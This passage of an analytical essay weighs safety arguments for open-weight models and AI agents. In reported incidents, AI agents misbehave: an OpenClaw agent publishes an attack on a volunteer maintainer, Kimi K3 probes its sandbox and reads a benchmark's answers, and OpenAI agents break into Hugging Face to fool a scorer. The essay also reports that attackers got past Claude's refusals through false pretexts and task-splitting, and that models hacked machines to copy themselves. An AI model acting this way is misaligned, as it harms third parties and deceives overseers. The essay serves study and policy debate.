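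Trained-in safeguards may be hard to preserve once the weights are public, because developers can damage them without meaning to. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Toh and Jain conclude that safety-testing the original model provides little information about altered versions.

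Training away the solution is the hardest problem because some people will do it on purpose, though they won't all want to remove the same thing. A thief who wants help breaking into a bank has a reason to remove the model's refusals, but he would probably keep whatever stops it from lying to him or ignoring his instructions. A copied solution might therefore prevent many AI systems from acting against their own operators, even when those operators are criminals. It would not prevent the operators from using the systems to commit crimes, which is the "bad principal problem" from section 1.

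The solution could also help if the most powerful systems used it to defend everyone else, but that depends on the leaders staying ahead, not on everyone copying them. The argument fails as a claim that one discovery would make all AI safe, even if the discovery is perfect.

### Most people never alter a model

A defender of refusal training can reply that this concerns a small minority. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, so the 6,500 stripped models that Stokel-Walker counted would be about 0.3% of that number. That share is a poor measure of how much the stripped models are used, but the download figures for GLM-5.3 in section 2 also suggest that many more people run a large model than retrain it. If a teenager asks an unaltered model how to mix cleaning products into something dangerous, or an office worker tells an agent to delete files she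 will need tomorrow, good default behaviour may prevent an accident.

If 99% of users keep the safeguards, those safeguards can still prevent most of the accidents they were designed to prevent, which is a good reason to keep training models to refuse. But that would not be enough protection if one of the remaining users could cause an epidemic.

Users who alter a model often mean no harm, and their changes usually damage its safeguards less than malicious tampering does. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, one Llama model had an average harm score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Tamper-resistant training may also be more useful in these cases than against determined attackers. In a much weaker attack, with short training and only 2% harmful examples, a well-tuned defence lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07.

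A company that fine-tunes a model on customer emails, a few of which are abusive or criminal, is in a similar position. It would benefit from a safeguard that survives a little careless training, and it has good reason to test the model again before using it.

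## Who can monitor or switch off a model that runs on private machines?

If a model's trained-in refusals fail, the company that runs it may still notice what a user is doing. According to the argument that **the provider will intervene**, the company keeps records, spots misuse, bans the user, repairs the fault and, in an emergency, switches the model off. These steps are a useful second line of defence, but each requires the company to control something that users control when they run the model themselves.

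| Step | What the provider needs | What remains if the user self-hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Requests that pass through its own servers | The user can keep logs, delete them or never start |
| Classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse) | Control of the software around the model | The user can install one or leave it out |
| Account bans | Accounts, and a way to recognise people who come back | Nothing, because there is no account to close |
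| Updates | A single version that everybody has to use | The developer can publish a better version, and users decide whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | Possession of every copy | The developer can take down its download page, but existing copies still work and others can repost them |
| Shutdown | Control of the machines | The owner can switch the machine off, as can a cloud company that rents it out or police who find it |

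Careful users who host their own models can do most of this without a provider. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers can log every request, scan for misuse and dismiss an employee who asks the model for help with a crime. But no outsider can do these things against the wishes of the person running the model.

### A spying campaign that ran through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which a provider intervened. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to attack technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

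The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, which a person then reviewed and approved in two to ten minutes.

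The individual requests looked harmless, but the attack went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved the classifiers it uses to detect hacking.

This was too late for some victims. Anthropic found evidence that the group had already passed its access to other teams, and closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic also sees only the use of its own models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that some attackers use different models at different stages.

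Detection can be much faster or slower than this. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean group that opened four accounts. Automated checks immediately banned two, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. But another group, apparently Chinese, used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets, and Anthropic found it only through ad hoc searching. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case in which criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

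People can also get around bans. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts that Chinese AI companies were using to distill Claude, other accounts replaced them within hours, and that one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic could still use its records to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, as it explains in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

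Even when a careful provider has full control, the safety argument holds only partly. Monitoring ends some attacks early and helps identify victims and culprits, but it doesn't reliably stop an attack before it does damage.

### The same campaign on a private server

If the spying group had run an open model on its own machines, some of the 30 organisations might have noticed strange logins or rapid scanning and thrown the intruders out. But each would have seen only the attack on itself. No company would have held records showing that the attacks were connected, who the other targets were and how much of the work an AI was doing.

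Investigators can easily miss AI's role. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a hacking toolkit with more than 88,000 lines of code that one developer made with a commercial AI tool in under a week. The researchers first thought it was the work of a coordinated team. They learned how it was made only because the developer accidentally exposed some working files.

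Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had similar luck in 2026, when it discovered an AI-run hacking campaign because the attacker's agent had mistakenly put its entire home folder on the open internet. OpenAI's safeguards had already refused some requests and led the company to disable an account it believes belonged to the attacker. But the attacker did most of the automated hacking with DeepSeek's model, through DeepSeek's own service. Unit 42 reports no intervention by DeepSeek, although the requests passed through its servers, where it could have blocked them.

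Self-hosting may not have been practical for most attackers in 2025. Check Point Research found that criminals on underground forums wanted private models to avoid bans and moderation, but complained about cost and poor results. In early 2026, before the release of GLM-5.2, one seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive".

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that before GLM-5.2, attackers who wanted a capable agent had to let a provider log their methods and targets, and defenders might later read the logs. Saxe thinks this deterred many of them. With GLM-5.2, they could avoid the logging by running such an agent on eight Nvidia H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere".

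The claim about ability is plausible, since GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.5 in AISI's network test, and Opus 4.5 came out after the September 2025 campaign. A state-backed group could surely afford the chips. It is less clear that logging deterred many attackers, or that they have since moved to models on private machines. Anthropic disrupted operations by suspected state groups and criminals between December 2025 and August 2026, so some still chose a monitored model. But its records can't show how many others left or never used Claude.

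### Why a release can't be undone

Once people have downloaded a model, removing it from the internet would mean finding every copy. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* scanned the internet for 293 days for machines running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models, and found 175,108 in 130 countries. That count includes only machines whose owners had left them open to the public internet. Nearly half offered tools that let a model take actions such as running code, and at least 201 used standard instructions meant to remove a model's restrictions. SentinelLABS concludes that no central authority could turn this network off.

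The developer can still help owners who want help. Most of these machines run models from the same few families, so if somebody finds a dangerous fault in one, the developer could protect many users by releasing a single corrected version. But owners have to install it themselves, and those who benefit from the fault won't do so.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release, because others can add abilities to it. Meta could not have tested how dangerous Llama 3 405B, the example from section 1, would be with reasoning training, because nobody knew how to do that training when Meta published the model.

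A better harness can have a similar effect. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Willison (2026) quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open model from 2025 could do the same kind of hacking in most networks with a suitable harness. This is expert opinion rather than a test result. But such harnesses are spreading. Anthropic reports that anyone can now download agent software that reproduces much of what the 2025 spying group had built. Lawfare adds that security researchers are getting better at using open models that trail the frontier to find flaws.

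Closed models can gain abilities in the same ways, but their providers can retest them whenever a new method appears and restrict or withdraw them if the results are bad.

While developers keep publishing better open models, old copies mostly don't matter, since a criminal can download this year's model instead of improving last year's. Old copies would matter most if the releases stopped, because people would still have the best model already published.

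### Can models copy themselves?

Shutting a model down also requires knowing which machines it is running on, which would be harder if it could copy itself to new ones. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues told 32 AI systems to make a working copy of themselves on another machine, and 11 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A system with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%.

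The researchers had given these systems access to the second machine. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, made the models break in first. Leaving out the runs in which a model refused, the success rates were:

| Model | Weights | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 19% |
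| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 33% |
| Opus 4.6 | Closed | 81% |

One of these models, Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded in only 7% of its 124 runs, largely because it refused in 77 of them. But refusal training offers little protection here, because people can remove it from an open model.

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B rather than copying themselves. Pan and colleagues had mostly tested open models for a similar reason. If an agent that relies on OpenAI's servers copies its harness to another machine, the copy still stops working when OpenAI cuts off its access. A provider that keeps its weights private can therefore still switch the model off, as long as nobody steals the weights.

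In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The whole process took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help.

The test conditions strongly favoured the models. The researchers told them to break in and copy themselves. Each target had one flaw that was easy to exploit, no defences, and the powerful chips a copy needs, and the models didn't have to search the internet for such machines. Most real computers could not run these models at a useful speed, and a company might notice somebody moving tens of gigabytes onto its servers. The tests also didn't measure whether models would try to copy themselves without being told to.

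The trend is more worrying than any single result. Opus 4, from May 2025, passed these tests 6% of the time, while Opus 4.6, from nine months later, passed them 81% of the time. Over a similar period, careful developers have given this ability less weight in their rules. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger stronger protections.

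### Could hosting companies do the monitoring?

A defender of provider monitoring can point out that few people own the hardware to run the largest open models. Most users probably rent it from a host, which can monitor its customers and cut them off.

How much a host can see depends on what it sells. A company that sells access to GLM-5.3 receives every request, so it can do nearly everything Anthropic did in 2025. A company that rents out a server with eight chips normally sees the customer's payment details and network traffic but not the prompts. It can still switch the server off if somebody complains.

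Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of open-model use that runs through hosts. SentinelLABS found that 32% of the internet-exposed machines it studied were on the networks of the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom or home networks. But the most common models on these machines had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to who runs the largest models. They also leave out private machines that are not exposed, and the businesses that sell access to open models.

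Even if a large share of use is hosted, attackers can choose the host that monitors them least. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes services that accept bitcoin or don't require an access key, and attackers who hijack unprotected servers. Saxe expects a black market in access to powerful open models. Check Point Research saw early signs of one when people who ran private models offered to produce forbidden material for others, but it notes that earlier criminal AI services mostly failed to deliver what they promised.

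Monitoring by hosts could still make large-scale misuse harder, because there are far fewer companies with suitable chips than people with a copy of the weights. It would work best for the newest and largest models. If models that match today's frontier run on consumer hardware within about a year, as Epoch AI's earlier finding suggests, users will need a host for any given level of capability for only a limited time. Monitoring would also reduce privacy for honest users, some of whom choose open models so that no outside company can read their data.

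### The AI Kill Switch Act

A law could require providers and hosts to be able to shut models down. On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model and cut off individual users, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as in committee.

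The bill covers a company only if it operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

These conditions fit OpenAI and Anthropic. They could also fit a large cloud company that earns enough from hosting an expensive open model, so the bill doesn't exclude all open models. But it would not cover smaller hosts, and probably not a developer that only publishes weights for download. A developer that hosts its own model could switch off its own servers but not anyone else's. It is also unclear whether a cheap fine-tuned version of an expensive model would count as having cost more than $100 million.

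The bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, even though its sponsors cited the break-in when they introduced it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the draft dates from 13 July, before the break-in became public, and counts incidents only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test, so the incident may have been exempt. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

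The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available, so later rules could cover smaller hosts. But they would do little about someone who runs a downloaded model in secret, because the government would first have to find the machine.

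## Does human supervision hold when anyone can assemble an agent?

A model that only answers questions can't delete a file or send a threatening email. Somebody has to read its answer and act on it, and that person can decide not to. So a person could still prevent harm even if the model's training has failed and no provider is watching. One version of this argument is that AI is safe while it only gives advice. Another is that AI can safely act as long as a person approves its actions.

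### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for advice-only AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example of a "tool" was Google Maps, which shows the driver a route but doesn't steer the car. A far more advanced tool could calculate which action would best serve a goal, show its reasoning and the alternatives, and leave the choice to the user. An "agent" would carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought people who worried about superhuman AI had overlooked tools as the safer option.

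Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave a broader account in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. He argued that together they could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could, while people decided what to ask for and which results to use. He allowed for agents that do limited jobs, but saw no need for an all-purpose agent with goals of its own.

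The essayist Gwern Branwen had already replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool has to wait for a human, who is slow and expensive, so a firm whose program trades shares by itself will beat a firm whose program only makes recommendations. An agent can also learn more by choosing what to look up and which experiments to run. If Gwern is right, users will want agents even if developers would rather sell tools.

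Gwern was right about the demand for agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell them, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used ones. The hope that AI would only give advice therefore failed while there were still few leading developers, and careless amateurs weren't the cause.

Researchers still argue for human approval. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a scale on which the user's role goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. A user who moves from approver to observer may no longer be able to prevent a bad action, only to stop the agent from taking another.

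### How a harness turns answers into actions

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to clear old orders out of a database. A typical harness works like this:

1. **Goal.** The harness gives the model the owner's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools.
2. **Model call.** The model replies with a proposal to use a tool, such as a command that deletes every order placed before 2024.
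3. **Permission check.** The harness compares the command with its rules, then runs it, refuses it, or shows it to the owner and waits for an answer.
4. **Tool use.** If the command passes the check, the harness runs it on the shop's computer.
5. **Result.** The harness tells the model what happened, for example how many orders the command deleted.
6. **Memory.** The harness saves anything the model will need later, often as notes in a file.
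7. **Repeat.** The harness calls the model again, until the model reports that it has finished, it reaches a spending limit or the owner stops it.

The rest of the loop works just as well without step 3. Whoever runs the harness can delete the permission check or set it to approve everything. They also choose the tools and decide when the loop ends. So even if a company releases a model only to answer questions, a stranger can turn it into an agent with a few dozen lines of code. ChaosGPT's creator did much the same in 2023 with a free harness.

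The model's developer keeps some influence, because a model can stop and ask a question even if the harness doesn't prompt it to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an operator can tell a model not to ask, and anyone with the weights can try to train it to stop asking.

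Users have good reason to add a harness, because it can make the same model far more capable. In 2024, John Yang and colleagues at Princeton asked GPT-4 Turbo to repair real faults in software projects. When the model received some relevant files and had to write the repair in one go, it fixed 1.3% of the faults. In their harness, SWE-agent, it could search the code, edit files and run tests, and it fixed 12.5%. The gain may be quite different with today's much stronger models, but few people who need working software would give up the model's ability to run the code.

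The harness also affects how safe a model is. Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to hide malicious instructions in material that agents would read while working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19% of the attacks when it had full access to the computer, and 6% when OpenAI's harness automatically reviewed its actions. Anthropic has an interest in publishing a rival's failures, but both figures are for the same model under different settings. A customer who saw only a safety test of the model alone could not have known which figure to expect.

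### How closely do people supervise?

Claude Code provides some of the best evidence, because Anthropic can study whole sessions. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. The February 2026 study found that new users let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

By June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were so broad that the agent could run almost anything.

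Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't by itself show that users were careless. To test for carelessness, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

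These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop owner whose orders are at stake. Owners might catch more dangerous commands, but they would get tired too, and even if they caught them three times as often, they would still miss more than half.

This weakens the argument for approval even where one careful company makes both the model and the harness. A person who has approved 200 harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one closely. People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks less often and about something larger. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Many of these users probably just wanted something different, but they had to read the plan to know that.

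Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can be good supervision if the user keeps watching. But between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of work without a pause, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and it seems unlikely that many people watch a screen for that long.

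Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. These figures are rough because Claude judged each action on its own, without seeing the rest of the customer's system.

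The picture is fairly reassuring about ordinary use. But nobody can compile the same figures for agents that run open models on private machines.

### What agent makers disclose

Customers often can't find public information about how well an agent is supervised. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the 30 agents they studied, and found none in 135 of the 240 cases. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight topics, while Moonshot's and Manus's agents had information on one. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself and not just the model inside it.

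Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four others, which act on their own, had none. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gave its user little chance to intervene between making a request and getting the result.

Staufer and colleagues may have missed undocumented safeguards, because they did not test the agents and only four developers sent substantive comments on the draft entries. But the researchers chose popular products, mostly from companies with reputations to protect, so agents that individuals assemble for themselves are unlikely to be better documented.

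Sometimes nobody has a full view of the agent. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets businesses create agents by filling in templates. By default, the agents need approval for their actions, but a business can set one to start whenever a customer record changes and to run without approval. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use the agents, and the customers can't inspect the model.

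Even so, these agents mostly work within a company's own databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere. This limit is close to Drexler's idea of a bounded service. It holds even when nobody is watching the agent, but fails if somebody connects the agent to systems outside the company.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free agent harness that became very popular in early 2026, makes it easy to assemble an agent. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw connects a model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, controls a web browser and runs commands on its owner's computer. Someone on a bus can text the agent to find a document on their home computer and email it to an accountant.

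Some owners leave their agents' control pages open to anyone online. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the public internet in January 2026. The researcher could read login details for connected services and, by chatting with the agent, take full control of the container it ran in. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites estimates that 63% of internet-connected copies required no login, and that 26% of 31,000 add-on "skills" had exploitable flaws. Requiring human approval does not protect owners who leave these pages open, because an intruder may be the one giving it.

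*Agents of Chaos* (2026) deliberately gave OpenClaw agents a great deal of freedom. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own operating instructions, and they shared chat channels with several people and other agents. OpenClaw Report, an unofficial website, summarises the results as unauthorised commands, leaked data and endless loops. It also relays an objection from OpenClaw's maintainers, who say they designed OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one user and never meant it for group chats.

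That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it is less reassuring about safety, because anyone who downloads OpenClaw can put it in a group chat.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, who had never agreed to deal with it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that the project was getting so many poor AI-written contributions that it had started to require a human who could show that they understood any new code.

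An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task that, Willison notes, was labelled as a good first one for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent then published a 1,100-word article on its own blog accusing him of prejudice.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's site The Shamblog, reproduces their statement. They called the agent a social experiment in repairing scientific software. When it told them about comments on its work, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". They had not read the article before the agent published it, and they left the agent running for six days afterwards. They also switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything it did.

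Nobody seems to have tricked the models into misbehaving. The agent's instructions, in a file known in OpenClaw as a soul document, were to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be obnoxious. The standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human only pretended to be an AI. His main evidence for the first possibility is the agent's activity record. The Shamblog shows that the activity continued day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in. The operator's own account cannot be verified. None of the three possibilities helps the argument for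 supervision, because either nobody was supervising the agent or the person in charge wanted the attack.

The operator had taken one sensible precaution by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so that it could not leak their personal data. This did nothing to protect Shambaugh. People who assemble agents have much stronger reasons to guard against harm to themselves than against harm to strangers. Matplotlib's rule requiring a human allowed Shambaugh to reject the code, but it gave him no way to stop the agent.

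### Who was supposed to secure the test?

MJ Rathbun's operator was hardly trying to be careful. In August 2026, a dispute broke out over an agent whose operators were security professionals.

Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested how well Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 could do defensive security work. The test environment was supposed to isolate the model, but Paganini (2026) explains in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* that the settings allowed access to a few sites programmers use to install software, including GitHub. Without attacking anyone, Kimi K3 checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the benchmark's official files from GitHub and read the solution.

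Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed the model, telling Bloomberg that Kimi K3 lacked the necessary guardrails, which made it "a very good hacking model" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Frontier had built the test with Inspect, free software from Britain's AISI. The institute blamed Frontier, replying that Inspect had no inherent vulnerability. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute also said users are responsible for configuring the software. Frontier said it had not intentionally allowed internet access.

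Singer is right that Kimi K3's safeguards are weak. When British and American government testers asked it to carry out attacks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, according to NIST, the US standards agency. But agreeing to hack is a different fault from looking up the answers to a test, which closed models also do. OpenAI's agents went much further to fool a scorer when they broke into Hugging Face. Running a closed model with its normal safeguards in the same leaky environment would better test whether guardrails would have made the difference.

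AISI is right that the gap was in the settings, but that doesn't settle how much a tool should protect users from their own mistakes. Callahan (2026), one of the news site Forkast's AI reporters, says in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* that Inspect runs a model's commands with no sandbox unless the user selects one. Its standard sandbox blocks the internet, but users can override this, as AISI does to measure what a model can do online. Frontier thinks such tools should start with everything blocked and make users open each connection deliberately.

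The test was safe only if the person who set it up understood the network settings. Moonshot had published the weights but had no part in the test, so it could not help. AISI had written instructions but could not enforce them. If Frontier had expected the model to behave well in a flawed environment, it was relying on Moonshot's training to make up for Frontier's own mistake.

Experts working with closed models make the same mistake. OpenAI describes a test by the security company Irregular in which models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failures behind that summer's incidents differed, but that in each case nobody was monitoring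 the models.

Most hobbyists never ask an agent to break into anything, so a similar error would usually do less harm. But even specialists who expect an attack can leave a connection open, so a safety argument can't depend on everyone else closing theirs.

### Can a few popular harnesses protect most people?

A defender of supervision can reply that most people don't have to get this right, because few of them write a harness from scratch. If the teams behind the most popular harnesses choose safe settings, millions of users will get those settings without thinking about them.

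*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* points out that companies often base their own agents on well-known open-source projects, or copy the code outright, so one project's defaults, good or bad, can spread to many others. For example, everyone who installed OpenClaw got its standard invitation to edit the soul document.

Claude Code is the best example of a safer default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

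In the experiment with paid testers, this automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the humans blocked 13.6%. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

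An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic warns against using the check in place of careful human review on important systems. It is still a large improvement for someone who was clicking "approve" without reading.

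Safe defaults help only if people keep them. Many Claude Code users had switched off a default that kept interrupting them, and people should be more likely to keep one that rarely does. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of permission requests that they had begun to bypass the checks. But Anthropic's figures date from before the default changed, so they can't show how many people have kept the new setting. Anyone who had already chosen a different default, including no checks at all, could keep it.

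This reply works well for accidents. The shop owner who wants old orders deleted doesn't want to lose this year's, and has no reason to turn off a check that prevents it. An open-source harness could offer similar protection by running a second model as the reviewer, at some extra cost.

The reply is much weaker when the harm would fall on someone else. If OpenClaw had held every public post until its operator approved it, the article about Shambaugh might have waited for review. But this operator had told the agent to stop asking, and could have turned off the approval step just as easily.

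## What happens to code review when the builder cannot read the code?

Software written by an AI agent can cause harm long after the agent has finished working, because people keep using it. Software companies have long had ways to catch human programmers' mistakes. The safety argument is that **an engineer reviews** the agent's code too, so the same methods will catch its mistakes.

Suppose a programmer adds a page to a clinic's website where patients can see their test results. A colleague reads the code, and automated tests check the page using made-up patients. The clinic then offers the page to 5% of its patients for a week, and goes back to the old version if anything goes wrong. These steps work the same way no matter who wrote the code, so an AI that makes as many mistakes as a tired programmer need not be more dangerous.

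But each step needs someone who can recognise a fault. Suppose that changing a number in the page's address brings up another patient's results. The page would still look finished to a clinic manager who made it by prompting. An experienced reviewer would look for this fault, but an automatic test catches it only if somebody thought to write that test. The week's trial reveals it only if a patient happens to find it and complains, and going back to the old version can't undo what strangers have already read.

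### Who builds this way?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025, and Collins English Dictionary made it the word of the year. By early 2026, Lovable, which builds whole applications from a description, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*).

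Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Lovable or Claude Code, counting only those where AI had written at least 90% of the code. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and took about eight days from first change to last. Around 96% were web applications, and 11% were live on the internet.

Many users of coding agents are not programmers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Software workers were still the largest group, but use was growing fastest among managers, salespeople and lawyers. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

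When Anthropic required hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, people in other occupations succeeded in 29% of the sessions that produced code, nearly as often as software workers (34%). But a passing test shows only that the code does what the test checks, so the clinic manager's page could count as a success by this measure.

### How often is the code unsafe?

Early AI coding assistants often wrote unsafe code. Pearce and colleagues, cited by Deng and colleagues, found flaws in about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions on tasks that invited known security mistakes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (December 2025) tested agents on tasks from real software projects and found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the code that worked. The tasks were too different for the two figures to show a trend.

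Deng and colleagues examined 200 live applications. Two AI agents, each following two sets of security instructions, searched the code for flaws. Another agent tried to confirm each flaw with a harmless probe of the live site. Two of the researchers then checked the results by hand, counting a flaw only if both agreed that an attacker could exploit it. They found 1,186 flaws in 182 of the 200 applications and rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. One healthcare site exposed a large amount of customer information.

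Given the 91% failure rate, a builder who can't check an application shouldn't assume it is safe. The rate isn't evidence that AI writes worse code than people do, because human-written applications were not examined in the same way.

More than half of the flaws broke a rule that the user had never stated, such as that the server must check whether a visitor may see a record. Breaking these rules often has no visible effect. Other flaws came from unfinished work. One application logged in anyone who entered a registered email address, and a note in its code said to add the password check later.

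To find out what would help, Deng and colleagues restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared, for each of 70 flaws, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran every task three times in each of eight setups, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Middle model (Terra), short request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 39.5% |
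| Stronger model (Sol) | 26.2% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |
| Request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Security instructions added to the harness | 11.9% |
| Request for code ready for production | 11.0% |

The middle model did much better than the weaker one, but the strongest did no better than the middle one. The original agents had made all 70 mistakes, but some of the large apparent improvement to 26% is probably luck, because the researchers chose only tasks that had gone wrong before. In 22% of cases, the same set-up gave both safe and unsafe results when repeated.

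The detailed request may have done badly because the agents followed its technical instructions too literally and used less of their own judgment about security. This is a problem for builders who use jargon they don't understand.

### Do people notice?

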